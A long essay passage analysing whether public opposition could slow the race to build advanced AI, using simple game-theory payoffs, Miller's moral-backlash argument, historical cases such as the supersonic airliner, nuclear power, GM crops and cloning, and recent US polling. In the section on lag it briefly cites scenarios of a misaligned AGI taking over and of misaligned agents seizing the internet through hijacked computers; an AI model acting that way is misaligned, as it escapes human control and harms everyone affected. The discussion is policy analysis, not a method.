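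If public opposition reaches the competing labs and states, it can change their incentives in four ways. It can penalize racing directly, through fines, lawsuits, lost customers or lost votes. It can reduce the compute they have. It can persuade leaders that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. And it can reduce the gains from winning, for instance if voters tax AI profits heavily or forbid the government to use AI for surveillance.

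The direct penalty from backlash is the easiest effect to add to the worked example, in which two equal rivals face a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if one or both race. The table subtracts this penalty from the payoff of any side that races.

| Expected payoff to one side | No backlash | Cost of 0.2 | Cost of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.615 | 0.415 | 0.215 |
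| Both race | 0.275 | 0.075 | −0.125 |
| It pauses alone | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.065 |

If public opposition lowers both sides' payoffs from racing by 0.2, each side does better by pausing if its rival pauses (0.5 against 0.415) and by racing if its rival races (0.075 against −0.065). This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, in which each side needs to be about 62 percent sure that the other will pause before it pauses itself. If the reduction is 0.4, pausing is better whatever the rival does, so neither side has to trust the other. The first change happens at a reduction of 0.115 and the second at 0.34.

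Winning is worth 1, so opposition would have to take away about a third of that value to make pausing the better choice against a rival that races. If superintelligence is worth as much as some people expect, a canceled data center or a year of bad press would take away far less.

### Compute, fear and the size of the prize

The other three effects can also produce a trust game, but in this example none of them makes pausing the better choice when the rival races, as long as racing improves the chance of winning. The risk is then 15 percent whether or not a side pauses, so by pausing it only gives up its chance of the prize.

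Mutual restraint becomes stable if leaders think a catastrophe is more than about 1.77 times as bad as a win is good. Reducing the value of winning from 1 to 0.57 has the same effect, because only the ratio between the two matters. A compute shortage that hits both sides limits how much one side can gain by racing while the other pauses. If the racing side's chance of winning falls from 90 percent to below about 76 percent, it prefers a mutual pause.

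Roussel and colleagues base their optimism on how harmful states believe a catastrophe would be. In their model, unlike in the worked example, a state that fears catastrophe enough can choose to pause even if its rival keeps racing, so they expect rising concern to make a pause possible in more situations. They cite expert warnings, government action, and 2023 surveys in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction and about 60 percent supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

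Much of that evidence predates the delays and reversals of 2025 and 2026. It also comes from surveys of ordinary citizens, while the model depends on how bad a catastrophe looks to whoever decides for the state. A president who doesn't believe in the danger may still give way to voters who do, but their opposition then acts as a direct penalty for racing, and it lasts only as long as they care.

Public opposition that reduces only the leader's compute can backfire by giving the leader more reason to race. By the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning pauses, whatever its rival does, once a catastrophe is about 1.35 times as bad as a win is good. If the leader lost enough compute to make the contest even, that threshold would rise to about 8.9.

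The size of the prize has a clear role in the model of Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the better firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is constant, the firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing when

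*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Here *λ* is the yearly rate of disaster, *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which profits grow if both firms race. If profits would grow by 20 percent a year and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, the risk has to exceed 10 percent a year. If taxes or reluctant customers halve the growth in profits, that threshold falls to 5 percent.

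Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can temporarily hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Public opposition that forced companies to disclose what they have built could therefore make it easier for them to slow down, even if disclosure did not directly slow any of them.

### When only one side faces opposition

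If public backlash imposes the 0.4 penalty for racing on only one side, that side pauses, because pausing is better for it whatever the rival does. The rival keeps racing because its incentives haven't changed. The risk of catastrophe stays at 15 percent, while the constrained side's payoff falls from 0.275 to −0.065 and the rival's rises from 0.275 to 0.615. If the backlash is weaker and the penalty is only 0.2, the constrained side keeps racing and its payoff falls to 0.075.

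This is the logic behind the warning that backlash helps rivals. It depends mainly on the assumption that a slower leader does not slow the follower. In the example, a lone racer beats a pauser 90 percent of the time, which makes sense only if the racer can maintain full speed by itself. A follower that learns from the leader's models may slow down when the leader does. If the lone racer won only 60 percent of the time, it would get 0.36 by racing alone and 0.5 from a mutual pause, so it would have no reason to race against a rival that had paused.

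Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any rival would race no matter what, and they add that a state that isn't racing has more ways to stop one that is. Amodei says that safety practices spread between companies through hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting those practices. He has a stake in this account, and a company usually gives up less by copying a safety practice than by copying a slowdown. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest new experiments on whether institutions can reduce the temptation for competitors who have fallen behind to take risks to catch up.

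It may also take much less opposition to make the rival pause once the first side has. If opposition imposes a penalty of 0.4 on one side and that side pauses, the other prefers to pause too once its own penalty exceeds 0.115. Strong backlash in one country and mild backlash in the other could therefore be enough for both to pause, if the second country believes the first has really slowed down.

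The example also assumes that the public penalizes only racing. Many opponents of AI don't distinguish careful developers from reckless ones, and a side that pauses in the example still develops AI, slowly and with precautions. If the public penalizes this as much as racing, the difference in payoff between the two options stays the same, and so does the incentive to race.

The 15 percent risk is also an assumption. A racer with no close rival might take more care. If that cut the risk to 5 percent, the constrained side would get 0.045, still less than in a mutual race, but everyone would face a third of the risk. Citizens who fear catastrophe more than losing might accept that bargain, though their government probably wouldn't.

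### Miller's argument for a moral backlash

These calculations take the cost of a backlash as given. Geoffrey Miller's *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) tries to explain where such a cost could come from. Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wrote the essay for a contest on how likely AGI was by 2043. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The arrival of AGI depends on how hard it is to build and on the talent, money, hardware and data that go into it. Many forecasts assume that those resources will keep growing.
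2. People tend to treat harmful things as evil, and two centuries of fiction since *Frankenstein* have prepared them to see AI that way.
3. AI will give them reasons to. Miller expects mass unemployment among professionals, sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, and violence by people who misuse or hack AI. Unemployed lawyers and journalists would be politically engaged and have time to organize.
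4. Moral disgust spreads by association. If AI becomes taboo, researchers will leave for other well-paid work, investors will sell, and suppliers will refuse to deal with the labs.
5. Stigma makes laws and international agreements easier to pass. It also makes them easier to enforce, because ordinary people report violators.
6. A strong enough backlash would therefore starve AI research of resources and make AGI by 2043 much less likely.

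Unlike most plans for slowing AI, this one doesn't need a government to act first. The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Miller points out that many investors already avoid tobacco, alcohol, weapons and gambling, but all of those industries are still large.

One commenter on LessWrong objected that, by Miller's reasoning about sex, governments should have banned the internet and video games by now. The commenter also thought companies would continue regardless, because the potential gains from AGI were so large and compute was getting so much cheaper. Miller replied that the benefits of AGI are speculative, and that stigmatized fields such as behavior genetics had also promised a great deal. Once AI is taboo, he said, the public will no longer believe in its benefits. That may be true of the public, but a company already making money from AI can see the benefits in its own revenue.

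Another commenter expected at least one country to decide that it needed AGI for national security. Miller answered that the United States was the only significant competitor, so American companies could prevent an arms race by stopping. That was arguable in 2023 but is a poor answer now that Chinese labs are less than a year behind.

In the hardest objection for Miller to answer, a commenter argued that misuse of today's AI will probably trigger the backlash, while most of the danger lies in future systems, so the outrage would not lead to measures drastic, well-aimed and global enough to matter. Miller said he still expected a backlash to slow AI, but was quite uncertain whether anyone could organize moral instincts across billions of people.

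### Friction without a taboo

A later post on LessWrong makes a more modest case, in which AI only has to be unpopular. It describes three mechanisms.

Public support makes people with leverage more willing to use it. Around 1900, American journalists attacked the big business trusts because they knew readers would buy the papers, and their reporting helped make Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against the trusts possible. Similarly, a lab employee who is thinking of leaking a safety report is more likely to do it if she expects the public to support her.

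Companies also try to appease the public, and their promises can constrain them a little. The post concedes that the oil industry's green advertising was mostly talk, but argues that it is hard to keep saying one thing and doing another, and that activists and investors can use a company's words against it. ExxonMobil published climate risk reports in 2018 after sustained pressure from investors.

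Finally, unpopularity creates political obstacles for AI companies. City bans on facial recognition, fights over data center sites and investigations by state attorneys general delay companies and cost them money. Even failed attempts to restrict AI matter, because companies know another politician may try. The author thinks that public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them, which favors people who want AI to slow down.

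In the worked example, friction would reduce the payoff from racing only slightly, probably by well under 0.115. It could still dissuade a company that is considering cutting a month of testing, where the gain from racing is also small. Friction has the same weakness as other kinds of opposition if it falls equally on careful and careless labs.

The author admits that negative sentiment can backfire by pushing companies into secrecy or empty safety publicity. One commenter claimed that most members of an online group in favor of faster AI had joined because they were annoyed by badly informed attacks on AI, mostly over art. The author replied that the group was tiny. The commenter also pointed out that many opponents of AI regard superintelligence as marketing hype, which doesn't help people who are worried about it.

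Ordinary Chinese people may not share Americans' worries about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 80 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products, compared with 34 percent in the United States. Drawing more attention to American worries alone would slow the United States but not China.

### The problem of lag

All of these mechanisms take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. McGuire cites two studies in which the capabilities of leading models doubled about every four months. At that rate, a law enforced two years after the first protests would apply to models 64 times as capable as those that people had protested against. That figure is only illustrative, but a rule written for one generation of models could easily be out of date when it takes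 effect.

Delays in public opposition matter most if a single system can decide the race. Residents who block a data center in 2030 are too late if a lab finished that system in 2029. The point of no return may also pass before the public notices anything. *The date of AI Takeover*, another online essay, describes a scenario in which an AGI is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its makers intend). Other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The takeover might still be years away, but protest could no longer prevent it.

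Opposition that may come too late is also a weaker deterrent. Suppose a racer in the worked example would lose 0.4, but only if the opposition took effect before the race ended. If the racer thinks that has a 50 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is 0.2, which is enough to make the race a trust game. Below about 29 percent, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The prospect of opposition might even speed up the race, since a lab that expects a ban in two years has a reason to finish before then.

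A late pause may also have to be longer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that has gotten ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause until the research catches up. If safety research moves at a quarter of the full speed of development, each year of racing past the safe level requires a three-year pause.

Acting earlier is not always better, though. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. By September 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right about both, the period when opposition could do the most good is short. Miller expected unemployment to provoke a backlash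 between 2028 and 2043, which might be too late.

Public opinion can shift within weeks, as attitudes to COVID-19 did in early 2020. Drafting a law, agreeing on it and hiring people who can enforce it usually takes far longer, so having a bill ready before the next incident could avoid much of the delay.

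## Earlier technologies that public opposition slowed or stopped

Public opposition has held back several technologies that governments or companies badly wanted, sometimes while foreign rivals carried on. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies that many had thought inevitable. Four civilian cases allow a comparison with AI: the American supersonic airliner, nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and human cloning. People remember such cases because the opposition had some success, so the cases can't show how often opposition succeeds, but they are more useful for finding out what helped it.

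### The American supersonic airliner

The US program to build a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that flies faster than sound, began as a race. Britain and France had agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, the Soviet Union was working on the Tu-144, and Pan American had taken options on six Concordes. In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to a faster American plane. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s that Princeton put online in 2019, compares the decision to the nuclear arms race. Officials seemed to know that the plane was premature and might be uneconomical and a nuisance, but saw no way to escape international competition.

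The main nuisance was the sonic boom, a shock wave that hits the ground in a strip tens of miles wide along the plane's whole supersonic path. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. Afterwards 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had claimed damages. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot. When Boeing's original design proved too heavy to work, the FAA accepted a plane more than twice the weight Kennedy had proposed. Its booms were expected to reach 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration.

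In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from his home in the evenings, and it grew to about 4,000 members. At first the league had no effect on Congress, which voted by wide margins to fund the supersonic transport (SST) as late as 1969. President Nixon commissioned two reviews of the plane that year, and both were strongly negative. He approved it anyway, and his administration tried to keep the reviews secret.

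Environmental groups then made the SST an issue in the 1970 elections. The House kept its funding that year by 176 votes to 172, but the Senate rejected it in December by 52 to 41. The following March, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion on the plane, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money. Time's *How the SST Died* reported that Nixon lost the votes of 17 Republicans, more than a third of his party's senators. An aide to one of the plane's chief supporters in the Senate later said that trading votes and pressuring senators work only when the country isn't paying attention.

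Historians disagree about what killed the SST. The historian David Suisman writes in *The Great Boomdoggle* that sonic booms were the key factor. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had more urgent uses for the money, and that expert testimony about the plane's poor economics was decisive. Van Riper, in *Supersonic Transport*, adds that Boeing officials privately worried that a failed SST could bankrupt the company.

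But the economics had looked bad from the start. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used, had found no economic justification for the program, yet Congress funded it for seven years. Public anger probably forced lawmakers to look at numbers they had been able to ignore. The two causes also overlapped, because many of the FAA's economic forecasts assumed the plane could fly at full speed over land, and the sonic boom made that unlikely.

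The United States lost little by dropping out of the race to build a supersonic airliner. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French state airlines bought it, and its makers built 20 aircraft after once predicting a market for 350. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months.

American opposition also directly hurt Concorde, the foreign rival. Shurcliff's league supplied about a third of the money for the British campaign against it. In April 1973 the FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over US land, and NASA says this ban and similar ones elsewhere greatly limited Concorde's revenue. The ban applied to all civilian planes, wherever they were built. Because Concorde needed access to the United States, a rule produced by American politics constrained American and foreign manufacturers alike.

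The ban has lasted more than 50 years but may end soon. In June 2026, the FAA proposed noise standards to replace it, with final standards due by mid-2027 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). NASA has developed a plane meant to make a soft thump instead of a boom. Earthjustice and the Sierra Club still want to keep the ban, partly because of supersonic planes' carbon emissions.

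### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered about 250 reactors from the 1950s on and canceled nearly half of them, mostly between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Opponents occupied building sites, challenged licenses and demanded stricter safety rules. Safety oversight made US plants ten times as expensive to build, according to *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023).

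Limits on building nuclear plants also held back the technology itself, according to Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. Then costs began to rise. With fewer plants under construction and fewer small experiments, engineers had less chance to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely, which made the next plant harder to justify.

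Opposition was only one cause. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates raised the cost of projects that took a decade to finish. Utilities were already canceling orders before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Korzekwa considers public support for the current safety rules a grave mistake, and the tenfold figure may overstate the rules' effect. Costs also rose in France, where the government strongly favored nuclear power, though much more gradually.

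Germany's Green Party, which grew partly out of the antinuclear movement, joined the national governing coalition in 1998, and two years later that coalition agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government postponed the phase-out in 2010, then reversed that decision within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. The last three German reactors closed in April 2023.

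Fukushima had very different effects elsewhere. France had begun a huge reactor-building program in 1974, partly because it had little coal or gas, and it still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. China stopped approving new plants after the accident but later resumed, and it now has more reactors under construction than any other country. Fukushima can explain when Germany acted, but Germany's large antinuclear movement, which had allies in parliament, and its plentiful coal to burn in the meantime better explain why it closed its plants and France did not.

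Korzekwa estimates that restraint lost some countries tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, because the alternative was often coal, which pollutes the air. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a lower range of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. By either estimate, a democracy can forgo something valuable for decades while its neighbors carry on with it. But much of the benefit would have gone to the public as cleaner air, which utilities could not charge for. Korzekwa considers this the best reason to doubt that societies resisted a strong temptation.

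The restraint also outlasted the protests. Regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit when a plant runs safely, so they have reason to stay strict after the public loses interest.

### Genetically modified crops

Europe had almost no rules on GM crops until 1990, and in the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of the technology. *Go Mobilize*, a history of the protests by an author who has also joined protests against AI, traces how quickly this changed. GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, during the mad cow disease crisis. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Both events made people more suspicious of what scientists and officials told them about food and biology, although neither had anything to do with the safety of GM food.

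Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified (GM) food rose from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, from 46 to 65 percent in France, and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. Several governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Campaigners persuaded all the major supermarkets to remove GM ingredients by the spring of 1999, and that June five countries refused to approve any new GM crops. Their refusal produced an unofficial EU moratorium that lasted into the early 2000s.

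The whole sequence took about three years. *Go Mobilize* found no protests of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s, although small stunts drew heavy press coverage. The industry had plenty of money. Monsanto, the American seed company, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998.

In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States, where over 90 percent of maize and soybeans were GM. But the Genetic Literacy Project's *Battling corporate takeover of agriculture* (2021), an opinion piece that favors biotechnology, says that imported GM products meet more than 70 percent of the EU's protein needs for animal feed. Opposition largely kept GM crops out of European fields, but it displaced production to the Americas, where farmers grew them for European livestock.

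One common explanation for the moratorium is that environmentalists had help from European farmers and firms that wanted protection from American competition. *Go Mobilize* rejects this and argues that the campaigners mostly fought business interests and won. It also says that writers exaggerate how much more cautious Europeans are than Americans. It emphasizes institutions more. National governments could set their own rules, Green parties held power in several of them, and the strictest countries could block decisions for the whole EU. Shoppers also had little reason to defend GM food, which was at best slightly cheaper.

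Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come* describes how the protests peaked in Britain in 1999 and faded once the government backed away from commercial planting, much as the thermostat theory of public opinion would predict. In New Zealand, they collapsed after campaigners failed to make a temporary moratorium permanent. A drop in protest can therefore mean that the public got what it wanted or that it gave up.

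### Human cloning

Dolly the sheep was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and the prospect of cloned babies caused alarm almost everywhere. Dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning. Thierry (2026) recounts these bans in a social media thread and cites them as proof that AI is not inevitable. Thirty years after Dolly's birth, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human.

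The law explains only part of this. The United States has no federal ban, and the United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding. Scientists mostly considered human cloning unacceptable, for good medical reasons. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloned embryos, and no reputable doctor would accept such odds with human pregnancies. Later advances weakened that objection. Researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, but no country has announced plans to clone people.

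*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists human cloning, nuclear power and the editing of inheritable genes among technologies that societies held back. Of the four cases in this section, human cloning is the only one in which restraint has held worldwide, and also the one with the least to gain. Infertile couples have other treatments, and a cloned baby gives no government an advantage over its rivals. Cloning shows that a global taboo is possible, but not whether one would survive if companies could earn billions by breaking it.

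Timing also helped, since most countries acted against human cloning before anyone had done it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping an existing technology from spreading. Korzekwa doubts that a research taboo could work for AI, because so many people have already built careers on it.

### What helped opposition hold, and whether AI fits

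The four cases suggest five conditions that favor opponents.

| Condition | Supersonic airliner | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | Human cloning | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible target | Flight paths, airports | Plant sites | Fields, shops | None | Data centers, but not research |
| Few suppliers or gatekeepers | Boeing, Congress | Utilities, regulators | Seed firms, supermarkets | Specialist laboratories | Frontier labs, chipmakers |
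| Good substitute | Ordinary jets | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Ordinary crops | Fertility treatment | For some uses |
| Weak military case | Yes | Yes, for power plants | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similar feeling in rival countries | Partly | Not in France or China | Not in the Americas | Yes | Weaker in China |

Data centers give opponents of AI a very visible target. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear plant (Gioino 2026, *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*). But anyone can recognize a half-built reactor, while a data center that trains an advanced model may look the same as one that updates a search engine, as Korzekwa points out. It may also be hard to tell which delays opponents caused. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*,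 consider aging power grids a much greater threat to construction than local opposition.

Like the SST, AI depends on few suppliers, since only a handful of companies can train frontier models or make the chips. But the SST needed new money from Congress, so opponents could stop it by persuading lawmakers to vote no. Reactors needed licenses and GM crops needed approval, which gave opponents the same advantage. American AI labs raise their money privately and generally need no license to train a model, so opponents would have to get a law passed to stop them, which is much harder than blocking one. Data centers are the main exception, because they need local permits.

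AI's opponents have a weaker argument about substitutes than the SST's opponents had. A traveler without an SST could take an ordinary jet and pay less. A company that gives up AI can go back to human workers for many tasks, but it will often be slower and pay more. AI companies can also charge for a large part of the value they create, so they have more reason to fight back than the utilities had. A reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) objected that no industry in such historical cases had been prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, as AI companies might be, though that amount is a guess.

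The military condition is probably the most important one that AI fails. Opposition to supersonic flight and nuclear power restrained the civilian technology but largely spared the military one. The 1973 ban on supersonic flight exempted military aircraft, and the US Navy kept running submarines on reactors while utilities canceled power plants. Nixon's advisers could dismiss any benefit to the aerospace industry as small because the armed forces already had supersonic technology. That argument wouldn't work for AI, because the same model can write marketing copy and help choose military targets. Governments might respond to a backlash by restricting consumer and commercial use while exempting defense work, which would leave the race between states mostly intact.

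Public opposition could stop a technology in one country without similar opposition abroad. Germany closed its reactors while neighboring France kept its own, and Europe rejected GM crops while farmers in the Americas planted them. Stopping a technology everywhere required opposition in other countries too, and that happened only with cloning. Germans and other Europeans could also let others go ahead because a French reactor or an American soybean field did not threaten their independence. People who believe that the winner of the AI race could dominate everyone else would be less willing to do so.

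*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that history offers little guidance on regulating a technology that could multiply economic output tenfold, because few if any such technologies have existed. It concludes that regulation might delay AI's economic effects, but finds no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades.

Opponents of AI may also need to succeed more completely than opponents of nuclear power did. The danger from nuclear waste grows roughly with the number of plants, so canceling half of them removes a large part of the danger. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, stopping most such systems would not be enough.

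## What the public wants, and how much it cares

European governments turned against GM crops as public opposition grew. American polls on AI look similarly bad for the industry, but they measure four things that headlines often conflate: worry about AI, opposition to a particular use of it or to a nearby data center, support for a rule on AI, and salience, or whether AI matters enough to people to affect how they vote or what they do. A person can have any one of these without the others, and pollsters can shift the result for each by changing a few words in the question.

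### How worried Americans are

Roser (2026) compared five recent US surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all of them, though the size of the gap varied with the wording. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Pew found that 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent chose a middle option. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 percent said more good.

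Roser used only surveys with random samples. He left out opt-in polls, which anyone can join, because they can be very inaccurate. In one of them, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3 percent agreed.

Public concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then stopped rising, at least on Pew's measure. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. The share has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since then, even as organized opposition grew in 2025 and 2026. One possible reason is that mildly uneasy and furious people give Pew the same answer.

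Other measures did rise. Nearly four in 10 adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor. Gallup (2026) found that the share among adults under 30 rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), only 41 percent of likely voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, the lowest share of any age group, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. Whether the young or the old look more hostile to AI seems to depend on the question.

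Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, 63 percent told Pew it was advancing "too quickly," even though Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16 percent chose (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). The extra option seems to have attracted people who would otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow.

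Answers about human extinction vary much more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When YouGov asked about technology in general, 41 percent were concerned that it would end the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) covers a poll in which The Argument magazine asked 3,008 registered voters how likely AI was to cause human extinction.

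| What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Concern that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct (Jain) | 27% say it is likely |

Roser takes the Quinnipiac figure to mean that 73 percent believe there is a risk. That is fair if even a tiny risk counts, because someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could say she is somewhat concerned. Twenty-seven percent hold the much stronger belief that extinction is likely.

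Worry about AI is common in both parties, but a gap has opened between liberals and conservatives. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. If the gap keeps growing, Democratic candidates may have more reason to campaign on AI, but a law that only one party wants could be easier to repeal.

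### Opposition to a data center

The best-known figure on local data centers comes from Gallup, which asked people from March 2 to 18, 2026, whether they would favor or oppose building one in their area to support AI technology. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 48 percent were strongly opposed and 23 percent somewhat opposed. None of the four possible answers was neutral.

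Unlike Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) allowed a neutral answer when it surveyed 1,330 adults from February 17 to March 20. It found 49 percent opposed, 21 percent in favor and 30 percent neutral. Among people who took a side, opposition was nearly the same in both surveys, at 70 percent in Annenberg's and 72 percent in Gallup's. Many of the 71 percent who were opposed in Gallup's survey probably don't care very much. Annenberg found only 31 percent strongly opposed, which is probably a better guide to how many people might fight a project.

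The reasons people give also depend on how pollsters ask. In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain their views in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 65 percent opposed a data center in their community, with 72 percent citing electricity costs and 64 percent water use, according to Texas Scorecard (2026). Those shares are high enough to suggest that Quinnipiac read out a list of reasons, since far more people will agree that bills are a problem than will mention them unprompted.

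In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between banning a local data center and allowing one with no rules specific to AI. Fifty-seven percent chose the ban. When the data center came with safeguards, including protections for workers and against extreme risks, support for the ban fell to 38 percent. More than a third still wanted the ban, so the institute goes too far in concluding that the lack of rules is what voters oppose. Opponents in Gallup's poll mostly complained about water, energy, noise and traffic, which a rule about dangerous AI models would not change.

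### Support for rules, pauses and bans

Gallup found that 97 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and security, but only 54 percent said that the government should write them. Nearly as many, 53 percent, said that companies should work together on a shared set, so a politician could satisfy many supporters of AI rules with an industry code.

Support for stricter proposals depends heavily on the alternative offered. In AI Policy Institute polling, voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66 to 21 percent. Campaigners on either side can therefore cite a favorable result.

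Polls on superintelligence show a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants to ban superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025 and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. A year later, Quinnipiac asked people what AI companies should do and gave them four options. Only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. Many people who would accept a pause apparently prefer a milder option when it is offered.

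The AI Policy Institute also found that 82 percent of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Some of this agreement is weak, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys and agreeing with this one didn't require them to give anything up.

Most people in the Future of Life Institute's survey still expected someone to build superhuman AI. This fatalism could help explain why few of the many people who support a pause do anything to get one.

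Voters have clearer views on who should make the rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16 percent wanted the federal government to bar states from regulating AI, a policy called preemption. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

### Safety first, even if China gets ahead?

Nearly every national politician who opposes a slowdown mentions China. If the public changes its mind when pollsters mention China too, public support for caution is a weak constraint on the race.

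The best available comparison suggests that raising competition with China doesn't weaken the public's preference for caution on AI. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 percent said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23 percent preferred speed, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In December 2025, Fox News offered registered voters a similar choice, but gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for speed. Balara (2025) reports that eight in 10 still chose caution and two in 10 chose speed. The comparison is rough because the two polls sampled different groups and Fox also gave managing risks to the United States as a reason for caution.

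Neither poll's questions stated that caution would let China win, so a voter could choose careful development and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway. A June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, reported by Time, made that assumption easy. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to impose safety restrictions and testing on every country, while 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to beat China. The most popular option required no trade-off between safety and staying ahead, and it is doubtful that the United States could deliver it.

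Many Americans think the United States has already lost its lead in AI. In June 2026, 36 percent said China was more advanced and only 12 percent said the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). A third weren't sure. American models still score higher on tests, but this belief matters for the politics of the race. Warnings that China might pull ahead describe what over a third of the public believes has already happened, and most of the public still wants AI to slow down.

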